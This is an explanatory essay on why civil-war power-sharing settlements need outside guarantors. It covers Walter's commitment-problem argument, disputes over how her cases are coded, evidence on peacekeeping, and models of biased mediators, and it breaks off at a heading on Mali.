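# Third-party guarantors of power-sharing settlements and their failures

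## Why would enemies who agree to share power need an outsider to enforce the deal?

A power-sharing settlement is an agreement that gives rival groups guaranteed shares of government, territory or armed force. Governments and rebels have ended civil wars this way in Colombia, Lebanon, Sudan, Zimbabwe and Mozambique, among other countries. Outsiders backed most of these agreements: the United States or Syria in Lebanon, Ethiopia in Sudan, Britain in Zimbabwe and the United Nations in Mozambique. A guarantor is an outside state, group of states or organisation that promises to enforce a settlement between others. A security guarantee is the guarantor's promise to protect the parties or punish a breach, with or without deploying troops.

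Power-sharing deals vary so much that Bell (2018) sets out a range of political options instead of a single definition. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) classify the arrangements as political, territorial, military or economic. Colombia's Conservatives and Liberals split political posts evenly in the late 1950s and took turns in the presidency. Sudan's southern rebels gained a regional government and half the places in the army's southern command in 1972. Former enemies then have to run a country together, and PeaceRep, a research programme on peace agreements, warns that power-sharing often builds the conflict into the new institutions without resolving it.

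Outsiders can also be mediators or peacekeepers. A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but need not enforce it. Peacekeepers are troops, police or observers whom outsiders send, usually with the parties' consent, to monitor or protect a peace. Their mandate states in writing what they may and must do. One country can fill several of these roles. At the Lancaster House conference of 1979, which ended the war in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), Britain's Lord Carrington mediated, and Britain then sent a Commonwealth force of 1,200 to see the agreement through. Most accounts credit Carrington's skill, but *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) gives more of the credit to the guarantee.

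### The forms a guarantee takes

Outsiders often sign peace agreements, but their signatures may mean little. Badanjak's *Third Parties in Peace Agreements* counts at least one third-party signatory on two-thirds of formal agreements, but many signatories are only witnesses. A guarantor has to promise something, and the promise can take several forms.

A treaty may give the guarantor a standing right to intervene, as one did for Britain, Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in 1960. The guarantor then considers intervention lawful, but is not necessarily likely to intervene.

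Sending troops is a heavier commitment than making a formal promise. Walter calls a guarantee strong if the guarantor sends at least 10,000 soldiers, moderate if it sends at least 500 before the parties start to carry out the terms, and weak if it offers only a formal promise. Syria had 30,000 soldiers in Lebanon in 1976. Five hundred soldiers could not stop a determined attack, but their government would lose face if it withdrew them early.

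Monitoring demands less of an outsider than enforcement does. Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) lists verification and operational support alongside enforcement among the things a guarantee can provide. PILPG's *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide*, a handbook for drafters, describes joint commissions on which the parties sit with an outsider, who often chairs the commission and breaks ties. Such a commission can establish that a party has cheated, but that does not mean it can punish the violator. Walter expects little from unarmed observers with no military force behind them.

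A promise may also rest on one leader's word. In 1972 Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, personally assured Sudan's southern rebels that those who came home would not suffer reprisals, and the rebels held off signing until he had done so. Sometimes a patron, an outside power that supports one side, makes the promise privately, as Richard Nixon did in letters to the president of South Vietnam before the 1973 Paris agreement. Private promises are the easiest to break. Walter counted a promise without troops as a guarantee only if the guarantor's leader or envoy had made it publicly during the talks, so that breaking it would damage the leader's reputation.

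### The commitment problem

Enemies who prefer a deal to war may need an outsider to enforce it because they often cannot be relied on to keep it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why. War is costly, so under broad conditions some division of the prize would leave both sides better off than fighting. Rational leaders can still miss that division because each hides or exaggerates its own strength. Even when they know everything about each other, they can miss it because one of them would later gain by breaking the deal and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

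Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither could trust the other to keep the deal. The threat of retaliation often keeps people honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't work here because the cheated gunslinger would be dead.

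To state the same point algebraically, let *f* be side A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first and *s* be A's chance if B strikes first, and express each side's losses from fighting as a fraction of the prize. A will respect a division only if its share exceeds *f* minus A's losses. B will respect it only if A's share is below *s* plus B's losses. Both conditions can hold only if *f* − *s*, the advantage of striking first, is smaller than the two sides' combined losses. If the advantage is larger, no division of the prize is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

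Fearon finds a related problem when one side is growing stronger. The declining side may attack now, even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rival would promise restraint to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, but both sides know it will have a strong incentive to use its new power later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a large and rapid shift in power is the mechanism common to these cases. The side that is weak today has to offer the strong side concessions not to fight, and some of them can only be delivered later. By then the weak side has become strong and would rather not deliver them. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by avoiding war. The gunslingers also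 fit, because a man who holds his fire gives the other the first shot.

Powell also gives a reason to take this account seriously for civil wars in particular. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually know each other's tactics and resolve well, so ignorance about the enemy is a poor explanation for a war that lasts ten years, even if it may explain how the war began.

### Why civil wars are harder to settle than wars between states

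By Walter's count, negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 percent of civil wars. She attributes the difference to disarmament. Two states that make peace can withdraw to their own territory and keep their armies. If one cheats, the other can resume fighting from roughly the same position, and may even have resupplied during the pause. The parties to a civil war have to share one state, which is supposed to have only one army. Each must therefore give up the troops it would need to punish or survive a breach before there is a court or police force it can trust instead. In Powell's terms, the peace agreement itself causes a sudden shift in power.

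Disarming in stages, with each side handing in a tenth of its weapons at a time, does not solve this problem. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, considers this option and others like it. Weapons are easy to hide, so step-by-step disarmament is difficult to monitor. Even if it works, both sides end up disarmed, and a side that plans to cheat can wait until then. Gestures of good faith do not help much either. A gesture risky enough to be convincing, such as disarming alone, is too dangerous to make, and a side that plans to cheat would also make a safer one.

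Besides surprise attack, the other danger is permanent exclusion from power. One side could win the first election, fill the ministries and courts with its own people, and never hold a fair vote again. Former rebels therefore ask for reserved cabinet posts, a fixed share of the army or control of their home region, regardless of how people vote. They tend to care most about the army. Robert Mugabe, then a leader of the Zimbabwean rebels, said he would rather give Ian Smith, the white prime minister, every seat in parliament and keep the army for his own side than the reverse.

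Both fears shaped the peace talks in Mozambique. In December 1990 the FRELIMO government conceded the RENAMO rebels' main demand, a constitution with multiparty elections, but the two sides did not sign a peace agreement until October 1992. Most of the talks in between were about what both sides called guarantees. RENAMO wanted a large UN operation, and in August 1991 it walked out, calling it suicide to accept a process that its opponent could so easily manipulate. A year later the government agreed to outside enforcement. The two leaders then settled on a national army with 15,000 soldiers from each side, and until the elections RENAMO kept running the regions it already controlled. The UN sent about 6,000 peacekeepers, and neither side began to demobilise until they arrived.

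Observers have also attributed the Mozambican peace to a military stalemate, a terrible drought, the end of Cold War aid and skilful mediators. Walter replies that each of these had been present at some stage years before the signing, and that even together they do not explain why the parties kept talking for so long after settling the main political dispute. One case cannot prove the theory, but the order of events and the aftermath both support it. After RENAMO lost the 1994 presidential election and the winner refused to form a coalition, RENAMO went on running the five provinces it had won and did not return to war.

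That ending also points to a rival view, in which the internal terms matter more than the outsider. In a later review of negotiated civil war settlements from 1945 to 1999, Hartzell and Hoddie found that peace was more likely to last when the rivals shared power in several dimensions. The two views are partly compatible. In Walter's view, the guarantor gets the parties through disarmament, and the internal arrangements hold them together after it leaves. The two settlements in her study that succeeded without a guarantor, in Colombia and in Yemen in 1970, fit this reading well because neither war had been fought between organised partisan armies, so the parties had little to disband.

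### An illustration in numbers

In a hypothetical war, a government and a rebel movement are fighting over a prize worth 100, and a settlement would give each of them 50. If they keep fighting with both armies intact, each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 whether it wins or not. War is therefore worth 40 to each, so both prefer the settlement.

Now suppose that both sides disarm, but the government could still strike afterwards, perhaps because it has kept an elite regiment on alert. It would win with probability 0.8, and fighting would again take 10 from each side's payoff. Breaking the deal is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to the government, compared with 50 for keeping it. The rebels would get only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. They can work this out before they sign, so they refuse and fight on, which is worth 40 to them. Both sides end up worse off than under the settlement.

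Changing the shares does not make the deal work. Giving the government 70 would keep it from striking, but would leave the rebels with 30, and they can get 40 by fighting now.

A guarantor can change the government's calculation. If it punishes a breach with probability *q*, and punishment lowers the government's payoff by 40, breaking the deal is worth 70 − 40*q*. That is less than 50 only if *q* is above 0.5. If the government's chance of winning rises to 0.9, an unpunished breach is worth 80, and *q* must exceed 0.75.

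| Chance that a strike succeeds | Value of an unpunished breach | Probability of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | any above 0 |
| 0.7 | 60 | above 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 70 | above 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 80 | above 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 90 | none is high enough |

When strength shifts towards one party, the guarantor must therefore be more reliable, and in the last row of the table even certain punishment is too mild. Terms that leave the rebels with some soldiers or territory make a strike less likely to succeed, so a less reliable guarantor is enough. Walter noticed this pattern in the six guaranteed settlements she studied. Haile Selassie's weak promise in Sudan accompanied some of the most detailed terms in the group, while the Lebanese agreements of 1958 and 1976 had few details but came with thousands of foreign troops. The pattern fits the arithmetic, though six cases are few.

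Two cautions apply to *q*. Whether the government is deterred depends on its own estimate of the guarantor, which may be wrong. The rebels may also want far more than the minimum, because a mistake could mean their annihilation. Walter remarks that a disarmament plan that is 95 percent risk-free may look fine on paper but still be unacceptable to the people who have to disarm.

### What makes a guarantee credible

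Walter sets three conditions for a credible guarantee. First, the guarantor needs its own interest in upholding the settlement, such as colonial ties, investments, an alliance or a strategic stake in the country. A guarantor with such interests is seldom neutral, but Walter does not think it has to be. Second, it must be able and willing to use enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. Third, it must signal its resolve in a way the parties can see.

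In the illustration, force determines how large the punishment is, interest and willingness determine how likely it is, and the signal determines whether anyone believes it. A guarantor can send that signal by stationing enough troops to deter an attack without reinforcements, as Syria did in Lebanon. Or it can use a small force as a trip wire, so that an attack on one party is also an attack on the guarantor's soldiers. Britain did this in Zimbabwe, where Commonwealth troops stayed with the rebels in their assembly areas. Mugabe later called their presence vital, since it kept the Rhodesian forces from attacking those areas. Advance approval from the guarantor's own government also helps, because it leaves one less occasion to reconsider.

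### Who guarantees the guarantor?

The guarantor also has a commitment problem. When the parties sign, it promises to enforce the settlement, but it has to act only if one of them later cheats. To extend the illustration, suppose the settlement is worth 30 to the guarantor and the burden of enforcing it is 20, so the guarantor would act. Then a new government takes office, a crisis breaks out elsewhere, or the guarantor's first soldiers are killed, and the burden rises to 35. The guarantor will no longer act, and *q* falls to zero. The guarantor may have been sincere when it promised, but the parties have already disarmed because they trusted it, and that is hard to undo.

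Concern for their reputation gives guarantors some reason to keep their promises. Under pressure to pull American troops out of Somalia in 1993, President Clinton worried aloud about losing "credibility with friends and allies". But a leader can decide that the loss is acceptable, and Walter gives several examples of guarantees that failed. In Laos and Vietnam, the outside forces left after the agreements of 1973 and the fighting resumed. In Uganda in 1985, the parties asked four countries for a peacekeeping force, Britain and Canada declined, and nobody carried out the terms. Chad's factions formed a government of national unity in 1979, but the African force meant to police their ceasefire failed to arrive on schedule, and the government collapsed within months. Walter also thinks a group of states will find it harder than a single state to make a convincing promise, since hesitation by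 any member casts doubt on the group's commitment.

A guarantor fails most obviously when it leaves or never arrives. Guarantors can also fail by backing rival sides, since each then has a reason to shield its own client from punishment. The agreement can have powerful backers while no party expects to be punished for breaking it.

A guarantor that does enforce the terms risks joining the war. The party it punishes will probably shoot back. Soldiers who came to protect the agreement then have an enemy and losses to avenge, and the other party has an ally it may not want to restrain.

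The guarantor may also take control. An army strong enough to punish either side is strong enough to rule both. The interest that brought it into the country gives it a reason to stay, and no one has promised to punish it if it does. Walter's first example of a state with enough force to make a guarantee credible was Syria, which "could occupy Lebanon". When her article appeared in 1997, Syrian troops had already been in Lebanon for 21 years.

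## Do settlements last longer when an outsider guarantees them?

Among the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, Walter found six in which an outsider guaranteed a settlement, and all six settlements kept the peace for at least five years. Only two of the other 35 wars ended in a settlement that lasted that long. This finding depends a good deal on how she classified a few cases.

### The six guaranteed settlements

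Walter included a war in her data if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year within recognised borders and the national government faced rebels able to resist effectively. She counted a settlement as successful if the parties had genuinely bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organisation, and the war stopped for at least five years, long enough to get past a first general election. When a treaty collapsed sooner, she recorded the eventual military victory instead.

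She then graded each guarantee by the troops behind it. The table lists the six from the weakest grade to the strongest.

| Settlement | Grade | Outside force | Main internal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | Weak | None, only Haile Selassie's promise | Southern regional government with its own tax revenue; southern army command split evenly |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Moderate | At least 500 troops | Extensive political and military power-sharing |
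| Zimbabwe, 1979 | Moderate | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | Universal suffrage; a fifth of lower-house seats and control of the air force for whites |
| Nicaragua, 1989 | Moderate | 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | Free elections; 23 self-governing zones for the Contra rebels, covering a fifth of the country |
| Lebanon, 1958 | Strong | 14,000 US troops | A four-member cabinet, half Muslim and half Christian |
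| Lebanon, 1976 | Strong | 30,000 Syrian troops | Security terms only |

The table shows the trade-off between outside force and internal terms, though Walter doubts that terms alone are ever enough. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and a mostly Ibo police force in their home areas. No outsider guaranteed the offer, and the Ibos, who feared a massacre, would not sign.

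The evidence for the trade-off is thin, since both strong guarantees come from one country and Sudan is the only case of a weak one. It also fits another explanation, that an outsider with 14,000 or 30,000 soldiers in a country may not need the parties to agree on much.

Walter also tested the main rival explanations. Longer wars, deadlier wars and stalemates ended in settlements somewhat more often than other wars, but none of these factors predicted the outcome nearly as well as a guarantee. Settlements ended five of the 14 long wars and three of the five stalemates. Mediation, ethnic division and the ease of dividing the territory had little or no connection with success.

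### How much depends on the coding

Walter's classification is also most open to dispute in Lebanon. In a note, she concedes that a massive deployment blurs the line between a negotiated settlement and one imposed by outsiders, but she counted such a force as a guarantee if it brought peace. Under that rule, a massive force that failed to bring peace could never appear in the data as a failed guarantee. This makes the reasoning partly circular, but only for the two Lebanese cases.

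The success of Lebanon's 1976 settlement is doubtful. Historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990, and *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) lists a Lebanese war that ended in 1991. Walter, however, treats the fighting of 1975 and 1976 as a separate war, ended by the Riyadh agreement and the Syrian army. Syria's later conduct also makes it hard to say that its troops were guaranteeing any agreement.

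Sudan's 1972 settlement easily passed the five-year test but collapsed in 1983, and Fortna uses it to show how arbitrary such cut-offs are. It is less clear whether the guarantee failed, because the south's guarantor, Haile Selassie, had lost his throne in 1974. Under Walter's theory, the settlement's internal terms should have kept the peace by 1983, so the collapse is stronger evidence against her view of those terms than against her view of guarantees.

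Chad may matter more than either. Guinea, Benin and Congo were to send peacekeepers there in 1979, but the peacekeepers did not arrive on schedule. A public promise by outside states to police a ceasefire arguably meets Walter's standard for at least a weak guarantee. Yet she reports no case in which outsiders offered a guarantee and the settlement failed, so she must have classed Chad as having no guarantee.

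The next table shows her result under different choices. It starts with her own comparison, then leaves out the 24 wars in which the two sides never seriously negotiated, because there was no agreement under discussion for an outsider to guarantee.

| Coding | Successes with a guarantee | Successes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's, all 41 wars | 6 of 6 | 2 of 35 |
| Walter's, only the 17 wars with negotiations | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 |
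| The same 17, without the two Lebanese cases | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| All 17, with Lebanon 1976 and Sudan as failures | 4 of 6 | 2 of 11 |
| As above, with Chad as a failed guarantee | 4 of 7 | 2 of 10 |

Guaranteed settlements do better in every row, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. If guarantees made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance about once in 440 tries, and a gap as large as the one in the last row about once in seven. The last two rows are also tilted against Walter's argument, because they apply a stricter test to the guaranteed settlements but not to the two unguaranteed successes, Colombia and Yemen.

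Chad also illustrates a limit of Walter's evidence that no recoding can fix. Her moderate and strong grades require troops on the ground, so both exclude a guarantor that promised soldiers and never sent them. Her cases are good evidence that a guarantor who arrives and stays can help, but they provide much less evidence about how often a promised guarantor arrives, which the parties have to estimate before they disarm.

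### Does the guarantor have to threaten force?

Walter concluded that peacekeeping helps to end a war only if it is backed by a promise to use force. Peceny and Stanley disagree. In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* (2001), they argue that outsiders ended wars in Central America without coercion, by promoting liberal democracy, which changed the combatants' institutions and even their identities.

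Of Walter's six cases, Nicaragua best fits their objection. A force of 800 paratroopers could not have beaten the Sandinista army, and the UN peacekeepers beside them were unarmed. Walter could answer that a small force can still act as a trip wire, and that both sides had other protection. The Contras had their zones, and the Sandinista general Humberto Ortega stayed on as head of the army after his party lost the election. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that much of the credit belongs to the settlement's terms.

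Guatemala is harder for her to explain. In 1996 the UN promised to monitor the ceasefire and to support and verify the rebels' demobilisation. Dwyer counts this as a guarantee, but one that offered transparency and practical help without enforcement. Fortna's data, published in 2004, show no return to war in Guatemala, El Salvador or Nicaragua. All three had UN peacekeepers, so they give little reason to think that enemies can keep the peace without outsiders, though they give some reason to doubt that the outsiders must be ready to fight.

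Peceny and Stanley also attribute to Walter the view that agreements were more likely to hold when the guarantee had more troops behind it. Her data cannot show that, because all six guaranteed settlements held, however strong the guarantee was.

Walter later made a weaker claim in a book on negotiations between 1940 and 1992. She credited outsiders who enforced *or verified* a settlement, and wrote that talks with such help almost always succeeded, whereas her article had said always. She also found that about 62 percent of negotiations led to a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of those, so only about a third of all negotiations ended in a working settlement. If disputes over land or elections were the main obstacle, most talks should have failed before anyone signed. The large number of failures after signing fits the commitment problem better.

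### Do outsiders choose the easy cases?

Guarantors choose which settlements to back, and that can distort any comparison between settlements with and without them. In a hypothetical set of 100 settlements, half are easy to maintain and half are hard. War returns in 20 percent of the easy cases and 60 percent of the hard ones, whether or not an outsider guarantees them. If outsiders guarantee 40 easy cases and 10 hard ones, war will return in 14 of their 50 cases and in 26 of the other 50. Guarantees would appear to almost halve the risk of war, but the difference would come entirely from which settlements the outsiders chose.

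A simple comparison can also understate the benefit of outside guarantees. Suppose outsiders halve the risk of renewed war wherever they go, but take on 40 hard cases and only 10 easy ones. War returns in 13 of their 50 cases and in 14 of the others, so the comparison would show almost no benefit.

One of Walter's two checks for this problem was to look only at the 17 wars with negotiations, which excludes wars that nobody was trying to settle. Among these, guarantees still predicted success, as did military stalemate to a lesser degree, but the length and deadliness of a war no longer did. High costs seem to lead enemies to negotiate but not to sign a settlement.

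She also checked the record of the talks. If guarantors had only joined deals that would have worked anyway, the parties should have signed as soon as they had resolved their grievances. In many cases they settled the political and economic questions first, then went on arguing about security. UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place. This is good evidence that the combatants wanted guarantees, and they are unlikely to have held out for something that made no difference to them.

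In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had already agreed on a new national army and shared leadership posts, so Walter blames the failure on the lack of an outside guarantee. But Britain and Canada may have refused to send peacekeepers because they expected the agreement to fail. If so, the lack of a guarantee was partly a result of the agreement's poor prospects.

Dwyer's research suggests that guarantors do think this way. Using data on intrastate conflicts from 1989 to 2014, she found that an outsider was more likely to give a guarantee if it believed the parties preferred a settlement to more fighting, because it then expected the guarantee to succeed. Its own interests and capacity also mattered. If outsiders judge the parties correctly, guarantees will tend to go to settlements that had better prospects from the start, and a simple count like Walter's will overstate how effective guarantors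 are. Dwyer did not measure the size of this overstatement. She studied why outsiders give guarantees and left their effects to later work.

### Peace with and without peacekeepers

Researchers have far more data on peacekeepers than on treaty guarantors, but at first sight the results are discouraging. Fortna examined 115 civil wars that had ended since 1944. The same parties went back to war in 42 percent of cases without peacekeepers and 39 percent of cases with them. The rate was slightly higher with a UN mission than without one, at 43 percent against 40. The difference in favour of peacekeepers was larger after the Cold War, when the rates were 43 percent without them and 32 percent with them, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

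Selection probably hides part of the effect, as in the second half of the imaginary example. Peace usually lasts longer after one side wins outright, and the UN seldom sends peacekeepers after such victories. Among the post-Cold War cases in Fortna's data, the only exceptions were Haiti and Rwanda in 1994. When she excluded the victories, war resumed in eight of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and in eight of 23 with them. Gilligan and Stedman had earlier found that the UN was more likely to intervene in deadlier conflicts, which other studies had found more likely to restart.

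Results from earlier studies of the effect had conflicted. Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild's 2001 study is the most relevant of these to guarantees because it covered only wars that ended in negotiated settlements. They found that third-party involvement made peace last substantially longer, but they counted peacekeeping missions as part of that involvement. Doyle and Sambanis studied all civil wars since 1945 and checked whether peace was holding two years after each war ended. They found that missions with large civilian staffs helped a good deal, while traditional peacekeeping by lightly armed troops did not help at all. Dubey then applied more sophisticated statistics to their data and found no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

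Fortna dealt with the problem by first examining where peacekeepers go, then comparing how long peace lasted with and without them. Her comparison allowed for other conditions that might make peace easy or hard to keep, including a military victory, a signed treaty, the number of factions, the death toll and the country's wealth. Instead of a five-year test, she used duration models, which estimate the risk that war will resume at each point, given that peace has held so far. These models distinguish a peace that collapses within months from one that lasts 26 years, as Rwanda's did before 1990. They can also include cases where peace is still holding.

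Fortna concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to stable peace. In an interview about her later book, *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, Legatis (2011), in *Q&A*, summarised the effect as halving the risk of a return to war. Fortna told Legatis that peacekeepers increase the disadvantages of returning to war and the benefits of keeping the peace, and that they ease each side's fears about the other's intentions. Walter expects a guarantor to play a similar role. Fortna credits peacekeeping with these effects even though she regards UN missions as underfunded, understaffed and burdened with ambiguous mandates.

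Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), three well-known scholars in this field, reviewed the statistical research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They considered it settled that peacekeeping works and urged their colleagues to study how, when and why it does. They acknowledged that the quantitative work has limits and called for more research on which mandates, practices and kinds of mission succeed. According to the journalist Sam Ratner, who wrote about the review, scholars do agree that peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians. But a mission can protect civilians and still fail to save a power-sharing government.

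### What peacekeepers can and cannot tell us about guarantors

Peacekeepers and guarantors overlap but are not the same. Dwyer counts a peace operation as a guarantee only if it is meant to reassure the parties while they carry out the terms that expose them to attack, such as disarming or reforming the army and police. Missions that only run elections, deliver aid or monitor human rights do not qualify. Fortna's data include many kinds of missions, as well as wars that ended in victory or an informal truce, where there was no settlement to guarantee. Neither Dwyer nor Fortna would count Haile Selassie's promise to the southern Sudanese, because he sent no peace operation.

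The measure of success also differs. Fortna defines peace as the absence of war, whatever happens to the issues the parties fought over. If a president stripped a former enemy of its cabinet seats and the enemy was too weak to fight, she would still count the peace as lasting. The party that disarmed in return for those seats would consider the guarantor a failure.

Peacekeepers and guarantors may also choose different kinds of cases, so it is risky to apply conclusions about one group to the other. Peacekeepers seem to go mostly to hard cases, so raw comparisons understate their effect, but guarantors seem to prefer settlements they expect to work, which would exaggerate theirs. Both tendencies can exist at once, since a war may be difficult by the usual measures even though its leaders have come to want peace. Fortna's correction for peacekeepers going to hard cases cannot remove the bias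 from guarantors choosing promising settlements.

*A New Era* (Schumann and Bara, 2023) is more relevant to Walter's cases in one respect, because it separates UN forces from those of regional organisations, coalitions and single states, and nearly all the troops behind Walter's guarantees came from outside the UN. The study covers 54 conflicts in 33 African countries from 1993 to 2018 and compares the number of peacekeepers in a country with battle deaths in the following month. Its main model predicts 60 deaths a month with no UN troops, a third fewer with 10,000 and half as many with about 17,000.

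UN troops achieved more when another force was present. Alone, they needed about 21,000 troops to halve battle deaths, but only about a third as many alongside a non-UN force. In the Central African Republic, French soldiers did much of the fighting against rebels while UN troops patrolled buffer zones and protected aid convoys. When non-UN forces operated without a UN mission, battle deaths tended to be higher where more of their troops were deployed.

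To guard against selection bias, Schumann and Bara repeated the analysis in three ways. They looked only at months with peacekeepers present, paired conflicts that had peacekeepers with similar ones that did not, and compared each conflict with itself over time. The benefit of UN troops appeared in all three. They admit that none of these methods fully rules out the possibility that non-UN forces deploy just as a war is getting worse, which would make those forces look harmful when they had only arrived early in the escalation. The study also measures deaths in active wars, not how long settlements last. Still, its results weaken any assumption that willingness to fight is enough to make an army good at keeping others from fighting.

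Settlements backed by UN promises have also had very different results. The parties signed comprehensive agreements in Angola in 1991 and in Mozambique in 1992, and the UN agreed to monitor and verify their demobilisation. Mozambique's peace lasted about 20 years before low-level fighting resumed in 2013. Dwyer notes that the parties in Angola never implemented their agreement and went back to war.

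## Must a guarantor be neutral?

Walter wanted a guarantor to have its own stake in a settlement, but an outsider with a stake usually favours one side. Many diplomats would object to that bias. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina in 1982, wrote that an honest broker must above all be neutral. The disagreement is partly about which job the outsider is doing. The outsider may tell one side how hard the other will fight, vouch for the other side's good faith, or punish whoever breaks the terms. Bias can help it do one of these jobs and prevent it from doing another. Most of the theory is about mediators, and only some of it applies to guarantors.

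### Warning one side that the other will fight

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asks when a mediator can persuade one side to make concessions by warning that its opponent will otherwise fight. The mediator loses nothing by giving such a warning, so the side being warned has to consider whether the mediator would have said the same thing even if it were untrue.

In Kydd's model, one state holds part of a disputed prize, as Argentina held the Falklands after invading them. With the values he uses for his figures, the holder has 60 percent of the prize and would win a war with probability 0.4. It does not know how costly its rival would find a war, but any cost from zero to 40 percent of the prize is equally likely. The rival would rather fight than accept the present division if that cost is below 20 percent, so the holder sees an even chance that the rival is willing to fight. The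 mediator has its own information about whether the rival is willing, which is right 60 percent of the time. The mediator advises the holder, the holder makes an offer, and the rival accepts or goes to war. A war would cost the holder and the mediator 30 percent of the prize each.

A holder that trusts the mediator will offer the rival about 58 percent when warned that the rival will fight, but only 50 percent when told that the rival will back down. The lower offer carries a higher risk of war. Kydd's formulas give the following chances of war, as the mediator would estimate them.

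| What the mediator has learned | It says the rival will fight | It says the rival will back down |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will probably back down | 3 percent | 20 percent |
| The rival will probably fight | 5 percent | 30 percent |

Whatever a mediator has learned, if it only wants to avoid war, it will always say that the rival will fight. The holder knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator that favours the rival has even more reason to give the warning, because the warning also wins the rival a larger share.

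A mediator that favours the holder has to weigh the risk of war against the holder's share. If it thinks the rival will back down, it will say so and accept some extra risk of war. The holder can therefore believe it when it advises a concession. But with these numbers, the mediator is honest only if it cares roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much about the holder's share as the holder does. A more partisan mediator would urge the holder to stand firm even against a rival that would probably fight.

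Haig admitted that his sympathy was with the British. When his envoy told Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight, Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose government was close to Serbia, went to Belgrade as NATO prepared a ground invasion, and Slobodan Milosevic gave way. Kydd attributes this to Russia's known sympathies, but he notes that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Milosevic's side and that the threat of invasion mattered. Milosevic also had evidence beyond a mediator's word, since NATO was already bombing his country.

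NATO accepted a mediator who leaned towards Serbia. In an earlier draft, also titled *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) argues that NATO wanted such a mediator because only a friend of Serbia could convince Milosevic that NATO was serious. Even a side that is bluffing may accept a hostile mediator if refusing would look like an attempt to hide its weakness.

### Vouching for the other side

Former enemies who are about to disarm may know how strong the other side is but still worry about whether it will keep its word. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator must be less biased to ease this worry.

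Kydd's *The Honest Broker* (2005), the working paper behind the article, gives the full model. Each side either cooperates or cheats. Some would cooperate if they expected the other side to, while others would cheat regardless. The mediator has some evidence about both sides and speaks privately to each about the other. It will be honest with both in a single negotiation only if it would rather see no deal than see either side exploit the other.

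A mediator that only wants a deal will vouch for every side, since each reassurance makes cooperation more likely. A mediator that favours the government will vouch for the government even when it expects the government to cheat. It could still be honest with the government about the rebels, but that does little to help the rebels decide whether to disarm. The best candidate wants a compromise for its own sake and does not fear war so much that it would give false assurances to prevent one.

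A mildly biased mediator may stay honest to protect its future work if parties stop hiring mediators who have vouched for a party that cheated. Kydd suggests that the Scandinavian countries, which specialise in mediation, could have this incentive. President Clinton had a much weaker incentive at the Camp David talks in 2000, where success would have brought enormous rewards and he could expect few similar chances.

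Kydd's two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of mediator. The unbiased mediator in his 2003 model is indifferent to how the parties divide the prize, while the trust-building mediator in his 2006 model prefers a compromise. Both models imply that a mediator interested only in peace will achieve nothing. Rauchhaus, whose neutral mediator also prefers an outcome between the two sides' positions, found that such a mediator could also be credible about the parties' resolve. Much of the argument over neutrality is therefore about whether "neutral" means indifferent to the outcome or in favor of compromise.

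### How biased mediators have done

The statistical studies mostly support using a mediator with some connection to the parties. Kydd cites Gelpi's work on crises from 1918 to 1988, which measured bias by alliances. A state that had challenged another did worse if the mediator was its ally, which suggests that mediators restrain their allies. Bercovitch and Houston studied 364 mediation efforts after 1945 and found more success when the mediator came from the same bloc as the parties. But a shared bloc ties the mediator to both sides, so this result supports Kydd's idea of the mediator as a trust-builder at least as well as the case for biased mediators.

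A mediator's bias may also affect what the parties sign. Svensson (2009) argues in *Who Brings Which Peace?* that neutral mediators, whose main interest is ending the war, tend to hurry the parties into a poorer agreement, while biased mediators take more care over terms that protect their own side. He found that biased mediation in civil wars from 1989 to 2004 was more likely to produce power-sharing and outside security guarantees. But if a patron insists on a guarantee for its client, the other side cannot necessarily rely on that patron as a guarantor.

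Favretto reaches a more complicated conclusion about powerful states. A highly biased power makes a settlement likely because the warring parties are sure that it will use force to uphold one. They doubt the commitment of a mildly biased power, and talks tend to fail. An unbiased power makes peace more likely again. These findings are hard to reconcile with Kydd's 2003 model, in which an indifferent mediator is useless, and with his later one, in which repeated mediation can make a mildly biased mediator effective but not an extremely biased one. The results probably differ because the third parties do different jobs. Kydd deliberately left threats out of his first model to study information alone, while Favretto's strongly biased power succeeds because it is ready to fight, and the parties can believe that threat without trusting the power that makes it.

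These studies deal mainly with whether the parties reach an agreement and what it contains. The weaker side also needs to know what the outsider will do several years later, when the party it favours breaks the terms.

### UN and French patrols in Mali

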